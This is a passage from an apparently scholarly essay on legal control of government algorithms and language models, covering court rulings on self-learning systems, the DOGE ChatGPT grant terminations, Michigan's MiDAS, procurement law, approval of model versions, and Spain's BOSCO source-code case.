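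In its press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the court explained that it had to judge the laws by what they permitted, even if the technology was not yet available. Hamburg's legislators had tried to exclude self-learning algorithms by replacing the word "analysis" with "interpretation", but the court did not find this clear enough.

The court held both laws unconstitutional insofar as they let the police analyse data as a precaution, before any facts pointed to a specific danger. About 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases fell under this part of the law. Legislators may permit such early analysis only if they narrowly limit the data and the methods, and the statute must expressly rule out self-learning systems. The court left open how far the statute must limit the methods when the police already have facts that point to a danger to, for example,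 someone's life or liberty. But it held that even then the police may use self-learning systems only with special safeguards, because their results are so hard to check.

The German court described self-learning systems as systems that refine the profiles police officers use or create new ones. An algorithm can create a new profile from old records in a single round of training, so fixing the weights afterwards might not be enough to avoid the exclusion. The court also warned that software with rigidly programmed functions can be too complex for its users to scrutinise.

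| Court | Use of the system | What it excludes | What it may still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseil constitutionnel | Decisions about individuals by algorithm alone | Systems that can revise their rules without the agency's control and validation | Learned systems that the agency controls and can explain |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Screening of air passengers' booking data | Systems that can change criteria or weights without human intervention or review | Machine learning, if people review the criteria and can explain the results |
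| Federal Constitutional Court | Police analysis of stored data | Self-learning systems, if police may search before facts point to a danger | Self-learning systems with special safeguards, if facts already point to a danger |

A ban on unsupervised change would let the benefits agency train a model on old claims, examine it, freeze its weights and use it, then repeat the process the next year. A ban on learning, such as Finland's for fully automated decisions, would require officials to write the criteria themselves. They might still use an algorithm to look for patterns in old files, but they would need their own justification for each rule they adopted.

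The stricter ban makes most sense where people can't discover that a system has singled them out. The Federal Constitutional Court pointed out that people usually don't know that the police have analysed their data, so judges get few opportunities to test and refine the rules. To make up for this, the court requires legislators to ensure that the police set general criteria in advance, document them and publish them. An agency that reviews claims has less need for a complete ban if claimants receive a letter about the review and can appeal, but it needs a way to notice when the criteria change.

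### The prompt as a decision criterion

One sentence in a language model's prompt can state an objective, the criteria for meeting it and a threshold. Writing that sentence takes no programming skill, so an agency may adopt new criteria that no developer, lawyer or manager has seen.

Court papers in the humanities-grant litigation confirm that this happened in 2025. McMahon recounts that Justin Fox of DOGE searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay" before he turned to ChatGPT. Anyone could have compared that list with the statute, which includes support for projects on the culture of minority and tribal communities among the Endowment's purposes. The same conflict was hidden in the ChatGPT prompt, which left the meaning of DEI to the model. ChatGPT classed a project to digitise African American newspapers from California as DEI because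 it preserved "underrepresented voices". McMahon found that the project fell comfortably within what Congress had told the Endowment to support.

Fox's instructions also required every answer to begin with yes or no, so ChatGPT could not reply that a short description was not enough to go on. Because a language model writes its text from beginning to end, an explanation that comes after the answer can't have influenced that answer unless the model worked through the question beforehand. Asked about a project to digitise historical books with movable flaps, ChatGPT explained that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

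McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to end grants, and had supplied them. That is possible, but the prompt's low threshold alone could explain many of the answers. Fox could easily have tested the prompt. Every yes contradicted the Endowment's staff, who knew the projects and had already judged the grants unrelated to DEI. The acting chairperson, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare any grant whose explanation showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused.

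The grant recipients could not have learned any of this from their termination letters. One version of the letter cited the President's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. When the recipients sued, the government at first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which described the selection criteria, the keyword searches or the use of AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

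This evidence changed the result. In a 2025 ruling, McMahon had found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without authority. In May 2026, after reviewing the emails, spreadsheets and testimony, she ruled for them on that point. She also ordered every terminated grant reinstated, according to the Authors Guild (2026), a writers' organisation and one of the plaintiffs. None of the three grounds for her ruling bars agencies from using language models. An agency with the necessary authority, a lawful purpose and a documented and tested prompt would be in a much stronger position.

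A language model can also invent a rule. In March 2026 Israel's Supreme Court ruled against the city of Ramat Gan, which had refused transport to a child with special needs. NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site, reports that the city based its refusal on an education ministry directive and court judgments, none of which existed. The city's court filings contained more invented references, and after the child's parent pointed them out, its next filing cited a Supreme Court position that did not exist. The judges treated this as a breach of an established procedural duty, not just a technical error, and ordered the city to pay the parent 30,000 shekels.

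Justice Noam Solberg considered such errors especially dangerous in letters to the public. Most people can't check the references in an official refusal and accept it, so the case is unlikely to reach a court. Justice Gila Canfy-Steinitz added that an authority that leaves a decision to an AI platform may sometimes be unlawfully giving up its own power. In her view, formally requiring human oversight does not solve the problem. People must be involved from the design and training of the system onwards, and those who review its output must examine the substance and be competent to do so. According to the site's headline, the court barred the state from delegating decisions on citizens' requests to AI, but the opinions it describes are narrower.

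A city that uses a ready-made language model does not train it, so Canfy-Steinitz's requirement can only apply to what the city controls, such as the instructions, the documents it supplies and the tests. Ramat Gan could have supplied the ministry's real directives and used ordinary software to check every reference against a list of them before a letter went out. This check would have caught the invented directive, but not a misinterpretation of a real one.

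Officials can also limit a prompt to questions whose answers they can check. Suppose a statute excuses claimants who report a change late if they had "good cause", and the benefits agency wants a language model to sort their letters. If staff ask the model whether a claimant had good cause, they repeat Fox's mistake with DEI. They could instead ask whether the letter mentions an illness, a bereavement or a mistake by the agency. The model would have to quote the sentence it relied on, or answer "other reason", "no reason" or "unclear".

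An official can compare such an answer with the letter in seconds, and managers have decided in writing which reasons the agency accepts automatically. Letters with another reason or an unclear one would go to an official, because no list can cover everything that might be good cause. The software would refuse a request only when the letter gave no reason.

### Versions, tests and fresh approval

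An instruction in a prompt is less reliable than a line of code, because a language model may misread or ignore it. The agency therefore has to test what the system does and make sure the system stays the same until the next test.

The agency needs to know exactly which version of a system handled each case. Developers of a learned system can freeze its weights before anyone uses it and give each set of weights a number. For a language model, the record should contain the provider's model version, the settings, the complete prompt, the case text submitted with it and the answer. The agency should also record who changed a prompt and why, as it would for a benefit formula. If a version turns out to be faulty, the agency can then find everyone it affected.

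Test cases show whether a version does what officials intended. For the late-reporting letters, experienced officials could read a random sample of past letters that gave a reason, and developers could count how often the model failed to find it. A small sample may reveal none of the model's mistakes even when it makes them. If the model misses the reason in a proportion *p* of such letters, the chance that a sample of *n* letters reveals no mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

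If the error rate *p* is 3%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 100 letters is 0.97^100, or about 5%. So finding no errors in 100 letters only makes an error rate above 3% unlikely. If 2,000 claimants a year wrote in with a reason, a 3% error rate would mean that nobody considered the reasons of 60 of them. Finding no errors in 1,000 letters would lower the highest plausible error rate to about 0.3%, or six people a year.

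Unusual letters, such as those in broken English or those that give several reasons, belong in a separate set, because they would distort the error rate. Developers should run each letter several times to see whether the answer varies. They should also keep the test letters away from whoever writes the prompt, who could easily adjust its wording to suit those particular letters.

Comparing two versions of a model requires checking which claims each selects, as well as how many. Suppose the old and the retrained model each select 5,000 claims for review, and 3,800 of the claims are the same. The number of reviews is unchanged, but 1,200 people would no longer face a review and 1,200 others would. Developers should find out what the newly selected people have in common. If 700 of them recently moved house, managers would learn, before anyone was affected, that the weight for a new address had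 changed.

Past records can't show whether the new model's selection is better, because reviewers have probably never opened most of the newly selected claims. Before switching, staff could review 200 claims that only the new model selected and 200 that only the old one selected, and compare how many were overpaid.

Agencies also need to decide which changes to a system require new approval. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests a "material-model-change trigger" for US law, which would specify when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies and therefore requires a new procedure. Caputo would also require a dossier on each system covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and would have courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards.

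Requiring a full procedure for every update would be unworkable. Caputo reports that changing one number in a US air-quality standard took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. But without any procedure for updates, agencies could change a rule by retraining a model. Caputo expects audits to take fewer resources than following a procedure in each case because an agency can rely on one evaluation for many decisions.

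Caputo's trigger depends on someone defining a material change. An agency can write its definition before the first update, when nobody has an interest in a particular answer. The benefits agency might adopt these rules:

| Change | What must happen before release |
|---|---|
| The software moves to a new server and every test result stays the same | Technical staff record the change |
| Developers retrain the model on newer files | Developers compare the versions, and the accountable official must approve the new one if it replaces more than 5% of the selected claims |
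| Staff reword a prompt | Staff rerun all the tests, and the official must approve the wording if any result changes |
| Managers change the objective, the target variable or the inputs | Lawyers repeat the legal checks and the official decides whether to approve |
| The provider replaces the language model | The agency tests and approves it as a new system |

The 5% limit is arbitrary, and a series of small changes could get round it. If each retraining replaced 4% of the selected claims, no single update would need approval, but after five updates almost a fifth of the selection could be different. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the last one the official approved, not just with the previous one. They should also report a smaller change if it mainly affects one group, such as people who have moved house.

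An agency can keep its own learned model for as long as it likes, but a provider may withdraw a language model when it chooses. If the replacement fails the tests, or testing is unfinished, staff need to be able to read the letters themselves until an official approves a new version.

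## Keeping control when a contractor builds the system

An agency can approve a threshold or compare two versions of a model only if it has access to them. Many agencies buy their systems, and the supplier has often chosen the objective, the training data and the threshold before any official sees the product. Officials may therefore adopt a policy without realizing it when they choose a supplier.

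### How a purchase becomes a policy

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) traces the problem to procurement law, which governs how agencies buy things. If a US agency itself decides how its system should treat people, it must be able to give reasons that fit the statute, and for a general rule it must usually invite public comment. Procurement law has other aims, such as low prices and fair competition among bidders. Normally only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase, and the Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from notice and comment. The same choice can therefore escape scrutiny if it is built into a product the agency buys. Courts can strike down arbitrary policies, and Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that a policy adopted in this way is arbitrary unless the agency has thought the choice through with expert help and made it visible to the public.

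A default setting is the simplest example. Amazon sold police forces a face-matching product called Rekognition, which by default reported a match if its confidence was at least 80%. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, used that setting to compare members of Congress with a database of people who had been arrested. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5% of Congress, and a disproportionate number of them were Black or Latino. Amazon's manual recommended a 99% threshold for many police uses. A force that never changed the default would have accepted far more wrongful matches than it would have at the recommended threshold, without anyone deciding to.

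An off-the-shelf model can also contain a theory about the world. Dozens of US police departments adopted PredPol, which uses a formula from earthquake research to predict where crimes will happen. The formula treats some crimes as aftershocks of earlier ones. Aftershocks become rarer with time and distance, but crimes don't have to follow that pattern, and police records contain only the crimes that came to police attention.

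Mulligan and Bamberger also describe a fraud-detection system at the US Department of Agriculture, which runs the food stamp programme for people on low incomes. In 2002 the department barred several grocery shops that served East African Muslims from the programme. Its evidence included large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars. The system was built on the assumption that honest customers shop alike everywhere. A newspaper reporter found ordinary explanations for the purchases. The women often shopped in groups of two or three. Many families lacked transport, so they made fewer trips and bought more each time. They might spend $150 on a whole goat and freeze it. They also ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound.

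Officials may be unable to find out how a system they bought works. Wisconsin courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, when sentencing a man named Loomis. He asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and in 2017 the federal government conceded that taking gender into account raised a serious constitutional question. It still advised against hearing the case, partly because nobody could tell how COMPAS used gender, and the Court declined to hear it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had considered how the tool should treat men and women.

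Wisconsin was not unusual. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a survey by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and details of how developers had built it. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would measure success.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat a design choice as policy if it limits officials' later discretion or settles a question of values. Under their proposal, agencies would give written reasons for those choices, assess the system's likely effects before adopting it, and involve the public. They also propose "contestable design", in which the system displays its value-laden settings so that staff can question and change them.

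The idea of public comment on contracts dates back to at least 1969, when the Administrative Conference, a federal advisory body, recommended ending the exemption from public comment for rules about contracts. The Department of Agriculture voluntarily waived the exemption from 1971 to 2013. But comment on every purchase would be wasteful, because most software does not determine anyone's rights. The proposal is useful only if someone identifies the policy choices before the agency asks for bids.

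### What US law says about private power

The Supreme Court set the outer limits on delegating government power to private parties in two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a statute that let some coal producers set minimum wages and maximum hours for the whole industry, because Congress had given power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of the people they would govern. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a new statute under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices, because the boards were subordinate to a federal agency that could approve, reject or modify their proposals.

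The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises communications for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue to get the percentage of revenue each must pay, which was 25.2% in early 2022. A private non-profit company adds up the revenue forecasts and estimates the costs. The group Consumers' Research argued that the FCC had in effect let this company set the charge.

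Six of the nine justices disagreed. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. FCC rules determine who can receive subsidies and how to calculate them, and if a rule is unclear, the company must ask the FCC instead of interpreting it itself. The FCC can also revise the company's figures before it sets the percentage. Consumers' Research replied that approval was a rubber stamp, but the majority considered it irrelevant how often the FCC changed the figures, because they could not take effect without the agency's say-so, "regardless of how freely given". According to the law firm Venable (2025), one of the six, Justice Jackson, doubted whether there should be a separate doctrine for private parties at all.

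This leaves agencies a great deal of room. If a vendor proposes a threshold of 0.8 and an official with authority approves it, the arrangement is probably constitutional even if she gave it little thought. It is less clear how a court would treat a threshold that no official knew about. The government could argue that accepting the product meant accepting its settings, but an agency can hardly approve settings it has never seen. The hardest arrangements to defend would be those in which the vendor changes the threshold after delivery without asking, or earns a share of the money recovered. A vendor paid that way would profit from a low threshold, so its interests would conflict with those of claimants, much as the coal producers' interests conflicted with those of their competitors.

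The ruling also covers only some of an agency's obligations. Even if the vendor has lawfully advised on a threshold, the agency needs a reason for it that relates to the statute, and the fact that the product came with that threshold isn't such a reason.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, would probably have passed the test in *Consumers' Research*, because state officials kept the final say throughout. One of its faults was that it averaged quarterly earnings, which made truthful claimants look dishonest.

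*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling by Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the agency and its contractors divided the work. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, studied other states' practices, drafted the request for bids and managed the project. The request called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and decide cases when people did not reply. FAST Enterprises won the contract to adapt its off-the-shelf product, GenTax, and created the templates for the system's letters. The agency accepted CSG's recommendation to spread earnings evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good figures, but it ignored CSG's advice to tell people plainly that the questionnaire concerned fraud.

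*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 appeal ruling published on FindLaw, includes a dissenting judge's account of how the MiDAS system treated people. An investigation began when a former employer objected to a claim or when the software found a mismatch between benefits and wages. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer if it was no. The questionnaire then asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers.

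| Reply | What MiDAS decided |
|---|---|
| She needed the money, or someone else had filed or certified the claim | Fraud |
| One of four answers about misunderstandings or late pay | A mistake, with benefits to repay |
| "Other" | Nothing; the case left the automatic process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

Most of the fraud findings resulted from people not replying to the agency's notices. This was likely to happen because MiDAS searched six years of old claims and used whatever address was on file. Thousands of letters came back undelivered. Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the telephone number on its notices.

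Anyone found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, with interest of 1% a month on the total. The dissent gives the example of a woman who had received $400. If MiDAS decided four years later that this was fraud, she would owe $3,232, made up of the $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest. The state could collect by taking her tax refunds and part of her wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, found a debt of more than $34,000 on her credit report as she prepared to file for bankruptcy.

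Estimates of the error rate vary because they cover different cases. Calo and Citron report that the state reversed 64% of the fraud findings it reviewed. Another review of 22,427 findings that the software made by itself found that 93% involved no fraud, although others have since questioned the 93% figure. According to the state's own evidence, MiDAS played a part in 67,740 fraud findings, and the plaintiffs say at least half were wrong.

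The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. In November, the US Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices violated federal law in six ways. Michigan's statute already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, so a lawyer who had compared the statute with the request for bids could have objected before anyone built the system. Stephen Geskey, who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had not reviewed whether spreading earnings was legal. He also said he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice.

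Claimants sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees in 2017. FAST argued that it had only done what the state told it to do. Lawson rejected this argument, comparing it to the defence of "just following orders". CSG argued that it had only given advice, but Lawson thought it foreseeable that an agency would follow the expert it had hired. He refused to dismiss the claims before trial, though he did not hold either company liable. The companies asked him to reconsider. In an order reproduced in vLex's *Cahoo v. Fast Enters. LLC*, he conceded that he had overlooked their argument that private firms can't be sued as if they were the state, but he left the ruling in place.

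By 2023 the only officials still being sued were Geskey and Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had run the agency from April 2014. US officials are immune from such lawsuits unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. The appeals court found that the four remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS accused them. The state took their money months or years later, after giving them 30 days to protest and a chance to appeal. No earlier case had established that this procedure was inadequate, so both officials were immune. The majority still said it made no sense to let a computer program make findings about a person's intent. The dissenting judge would have sent the case to a jury, reasoning that the harm was done once MiDAS had declared people guilty. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then.

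The state itself had less protection. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of seven justices allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their rights under Michigan's constitution. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that if the state violates such rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes", quoted in the Associated Press's *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). The Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, a legal guide, lists exceptions where the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government and where another branch already provides an adequate remedy. About 40,000 workers could sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

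### What the contract must reserve

In its contract with Michigan, FAST agreed that its letter templates would meet federal and state requirements for delivery, and it had described its product as compliant with the law. Such promises may help an agency recover money from a supplier afterwards, but a contract needs other terms to give officials control over the system while it is running.

The agency must be able to set and change every parameter that affects people. The hypothetical benefits agency could require its supplier to deliver the software with no threshold set, so that it can't run until the accountable official enters one. Staff should be able to change the threshold themselves, without waiting for the supplier or paying for a new order. The FCC's rule about unclear points also works as a contract term. If developers find a question that the statute and the specification don't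 answer, such as how to treat a claimant with no weekly wage records, they must ask the agency in writing and wait for a written answer.

The contract should also give auditors, judges and claimants' experts access to the system's weights or rules, a description of its training data, its test results and a record of how it handled each case. If the agency leaves this out, the supplier can later call the material a trade secret, as happened when Houston teachers challenged the scores used to judge their work. A supplier with real secrets can ask the court to restrict who sees them. Whether to publish the source code is a separate decision.

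A supplier that sells one product to many customers will want to update it for all of them at once. The contract should give the agency written notice of each change, a copy of the new version to test, and the right to stay on the old version until it approves the new one. The supplier could install urgent security fixes before approval, provided it reruns the agency's test cases and reports any result that changes.

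An agency that can't leave its supplier has little power to enforce these terms. AgID's *Bozza di Linee Guida per lo sviluppo di sistemi di Intelligenza Artificiale*, draft guidelines from Italy's digital agency, includes sample contract clauses on portability and reversibility, which let an agency move a system to another supplier or take it back. All of these terms belong in the request for bids, because the agency has much less bargaining power after it signs the contract.

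### Agencies that can't use their rights

The obvious objection is that most agencies wouldn't know what to do with a file of model weights. Mulligan and Bamberger accept that staff often lack the skill to assess a design, and that buying a finished product can be a realistic choice given what the agency can manage. Michigan hired CSG because it knew it needed professional help. CSG drafted the requirements and then monitored the system's performance, so the agency depended on it for both the design and much of the oversight.

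Mulligan and Bamberger propose a shared team of experts who work for many agencies, modeled on the US Digital Service and 18F, two federal units created under the Obama administration. In early 2025 the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service and closed 18F, so a shared team can disappear before the systems it is supposed to supervise.

But some of the missing knowledge was not technical. An experienced unemployment officer could have spotted the averaging error, and someone who knew the Somali shops could have explained the whole-dollar payments. Staff who can't read code can still ask a supplier to run 50 awkward cases through the system and show how many people it would flag at three different thresholds. Access rights also help people outside the agency. Michigan's Auditor General exposed faults that the agency's managers had missed or tolerated.

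Learned systems are harder to check because the work takes a statistician as well as experienced staff. An agency without a statistician can hire an independent reviewer that did not design the system or advise on it, and should include the cost of the review when it compares bids. If it can't afford the review, it should buy a simpler system whose results its own staff can work out by hand.

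## Approving and publishing the choices

With the right contract, an agency can inspect and change every setting that affects people. Someone still has to approve those settings, and the agency has to decide whether to consult the public first and how much to publish afterwards.

### Who signs

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 covers any act that an agency carries out entirely by electronic means, with no public employee directly involved. Before the software runs, the agency must establish which body or bodies are responsible for the specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing the system and its source code. It must also name the body responsible for the result if someone appeals.

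The Tesorería General de la Seguridad Social's *Resolución de 17 de junio de 2024* (2024) applies these requirements to the routine task of authorising people to submit social security data online. A department that handles contributions writes the specifications, and the social security IT office designs and programs the software. Each decision counts as one made by the head of the provincial office that received the application. Anyone who disagrees has a month to appeal to the Directorate-General. A 2021 decree also requires national agencies to publish such resolutions on their official websites, with details of how to appeal.

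This gives an applicant someone to complain to, but it is a weak check on the software because the IT office supervises and audits its own code. Article 41 permits this because an agency can name one body for every role. It also only requires agencies to name offices, not people. It is better to name a person too, as Finland's deployment decision does, because only a person can explain why they preferred one threshold to another.

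US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the President, issued it to replace a Biden-era memorandum. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both documents to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. M-25-21 requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI (AI that could have significant effects on the public). Agencies must have a plan for suspending any such system that performs badly until it complies, and must give it up if they can't properly reduce the risk.

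Unlike Article 41, M-25-21 can apply when an official takes the final decision. It is less definite about who signs, because although each agency must have a Chief AI Officer, agency heads can delegate the acceptance of risk to "appropriate officials throughout the agency". The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably couldn't sue over a missing signature or one by the wrong person.

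The safeguards apply when the AI's output is a principal basis for a significant decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, explained how it interprets this test for hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, a system that summarises applications is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record, but is high-impact if officials simply ratify its output. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that tools for evaluating applicants would probably escape the stricter requirements.

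An official who finds that a system is not high-impact must document the finding and send it to the Chief AI Officer. An agency that wants to skip a safeguard for a high-impact system needs a waiver, which it must disclose publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. An agency that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to classify its system as not high-impact. The finding may also become false later, for example if managers double the caseload and officials stop reading the applications.

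The hypothetical benefits agency could combine the Spanish and Finnish approaches. The official with the power to review claims would sign for the objective and the threshold. The agency would name one office for the specifications, another for the programming, and a third, involved in neither, for the audit.

### When new software amounts to a new rule

US agencies have a duty to invite public comment on new rules, but it doesn't cover guidance, which advises officials without binding them, or rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure. Software doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, finds it unclear what would make an algorithm binding and whom it would bind.

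*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* concerned the home-care algorithm that officials later couldn't explain in court. For about 17 years, nurses had used their judgement to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed, commonly up to 56 a week. In 2016 the department began sorting people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours, and the nurses lost their discretion. The plaintiffs estimated that their hours fell by 43% on average (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). People went without food, stayed in soiled clothing and missed treatments, according to Midpage's case summary (2017).

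The department had held a rulemaking in late 2015 to renew and combine its care programmes. The plaintiffs said the published notice did not mention the new method of setting hours. The department replied that it had substantially complied with the notice requirement and that the people affected knew about the change anyway. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method, because the plaintiffs were likely to prove the notice was inadequate.

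On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules allowing its use. Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule and that the state's Legislative Council approved it the same week. The register in the State of Arkansas' *Arkansas Administrative Rules* dates the rule 18 May. The emergency rule used the same method, and Griffen blocked it and held the department in contempt because the public had again had no chance to comment.

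The Arkansas Supreme Court disagreed in 2019. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the court held that the department had properly used the state's procedure for emergency rules and so had not violated the express terms of Griffen's order. Arkansas Online reports that Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, arguing that the department had presented no evidence to justify an emergency. For instance, it hadn't indicated that it had asked the federal Medicaid authorities whether it could use another method. The Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) records that the department had meanwhile adopted a new rule and the trial court had lifted its ban.

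*Ledgerwood* therefore supports only the claim that if a formula replaces officials' judgement about how much help people receive, the agency must tell the public about the formula when it proposes the rule. The judges did not decide whether the formula was any good, so the department could bring it back within four days. The judge in the Idaho case did rule on the formula itself.

Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes a change that was much harder to see than Arkansas's, which was at least visible to the people who lost care. Examiners who make the initial decision on a US disability claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through the five steps of the legal test in a series of screens, then generates a standard explanation of the decision. If the claimant appeals, that explanation is a key part of the record that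 judges see.

With version 9.0, the Social Security Administration configured eCAT to stop examiners from inadvertently basing a decision on Rule 204.00, part of the grid the agency uses to decide whether a claimant could do other work. The agency did not amend the regulation. The change may have prevented real mistakes, and Talbert doesn't estimate how many decisions it affected. Talbert is concerned that examiners can't record reasoning that the program doesn't offer. A judge who reads the file can see that the reasoning is missing, but not that the software, rather than the examiner, ruled it out.

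Immigration and Customs Enforcement also acted without formal rulemaking when it removed "release" from the recommendations that its risk assessment software could make about people it might detain. Talbert cites a study that estimated this halved the number of releases.

Talbert proposes that agencies consider notice and comment for a system that meets three conditions:

- officials must use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests
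- it limits, across all cases, the lawful ways in which officials can reason
- it shapes the official record that courts review

A change to a screen or a threshold would not count if it neither altered the available reasoning nor materially affected outcomes. Talbert sees the condition about the record as the main limit on the proposal, but that condition would exclude some of the worst systems. For example, the government's first record of the humanities grant terminations did not mention ChatGPT. An agency could escape Talbert's test by keeping its software out of the record, so the other two conditions should be enough.

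Agencies can reply that these are internal tools that merely organise decisions about individuals, and that the law exempts procedure from public comment. They can also argue that if they had to consult on every update, they would update less often and leave known errors in place.

Haim goes further and doubts that courts and legislatures can supervise algorithms well. Lawsuits are sporadic and concentrate on individual errors, whereas a faulty algorithm affects a whole system. Haim notes that repeated reforms and court cases failed to fix US disability decisions, while measures inside agencies have often improved accuracy more. Haim therefore puts more trust in "internal law", the guidelines, procedures and quality checks that agencies set for themselves. These would require agencies to evaluate their systems continuously and plan how officials will work with the output, instead of just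 requiring that a person be involved.

Internal law is probably better for routine improvement, because outsiders rarely know which screen or input is causing errors. It is less reliable when managers would rather ignore the errors, as happened with Robodebt and Idaho's budget formula. Haim acknowledges that misaligned incentives can undermine internal governance and still sees a role for outside law in requiring transparency and oversight.

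An agency can consult and still update a system often if it consults on the system's limits rather than on every version. The benefits agency could ask for comments on the objective, the kinds of information the software uses, the action that follows a high score and a range for the threshold. The accountable official could then approve retrained models within those limits, and the agency would consult again before going outside them. US law might not require any of this for software that only chooses which claims staff open. A formula that sets the amount of a benefit is much closer to *Ledgerwood*, and the agency should expect to need a rulemaking.

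### What the public sees

France's Digital Republic Law of 2016 requires agencies to publish the rules of the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions. The law also treats source code as an official document that agencies must release in certain circumstances. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by a group that campaigns for free software, notes that French courts have still sometimes blocked access to code.

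A published rule describes what the agency believes its software does, which may differ from what the software actually does. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) considered whether outsiders can demand the code to check whether the two match.

The case concerned BOSCO, a program that decides whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO returns a green or red flag, and the company must follow the result. Rejected applicants learn that they don't meet the requirements, but not why. FSFE describes a retired widow whom BOSCO rejected even though she qualified regardless of income. It also reports that only about 1.5 million of an estimated 4.5 million eligible people were receiving the discount, though many of the others may never have applied.

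In 2018 Civio, a non-profit organisation that monitors public bodies, asked the ministry for BOSCO's specifications, test results and source code. Civio obtained a description of how the program worked and a set of test cases, but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned their rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the code. The court reasoned that a functional description does not let anyone check exactly whether the program's instructions match the law. The need to check was greater because BOSCO gave applicants no reasons, repeated any error automatically and had no independent supervisor.

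The government relied on copyright and security. Civio had argued that the code was in effect a regulation, which copyright doesn't cover. The court rejected this and treated BOSCO as a tool for applying the rules, whereas Italy's Council of State had treated the teacher-placement algorithm as a rule in its own right. But the court thought copyright's main aims, rewarding creators and encouraging investment, mattered much less for a program the state had written to carry out its own duties. The ministry could also protect its rights by making Civio sign an undertaking not to publish or reuse the code.

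The security objection was more serious. The ministry's experts had warned that attackers could study the code for flaws and use them to reach tax records or information about disability and gender-based violence. The court accepted that disclosure increases this risk, but pointed out that the same is true of any program, so if the risk were enough by itself, nobody could ever see an agency's source code. BOSCO's code contained no personal data, and outside scrutiny could reveal flaws early. Spain had also published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. The court weighed these points against a risk that the government had not described precisely, and decided for Civio.

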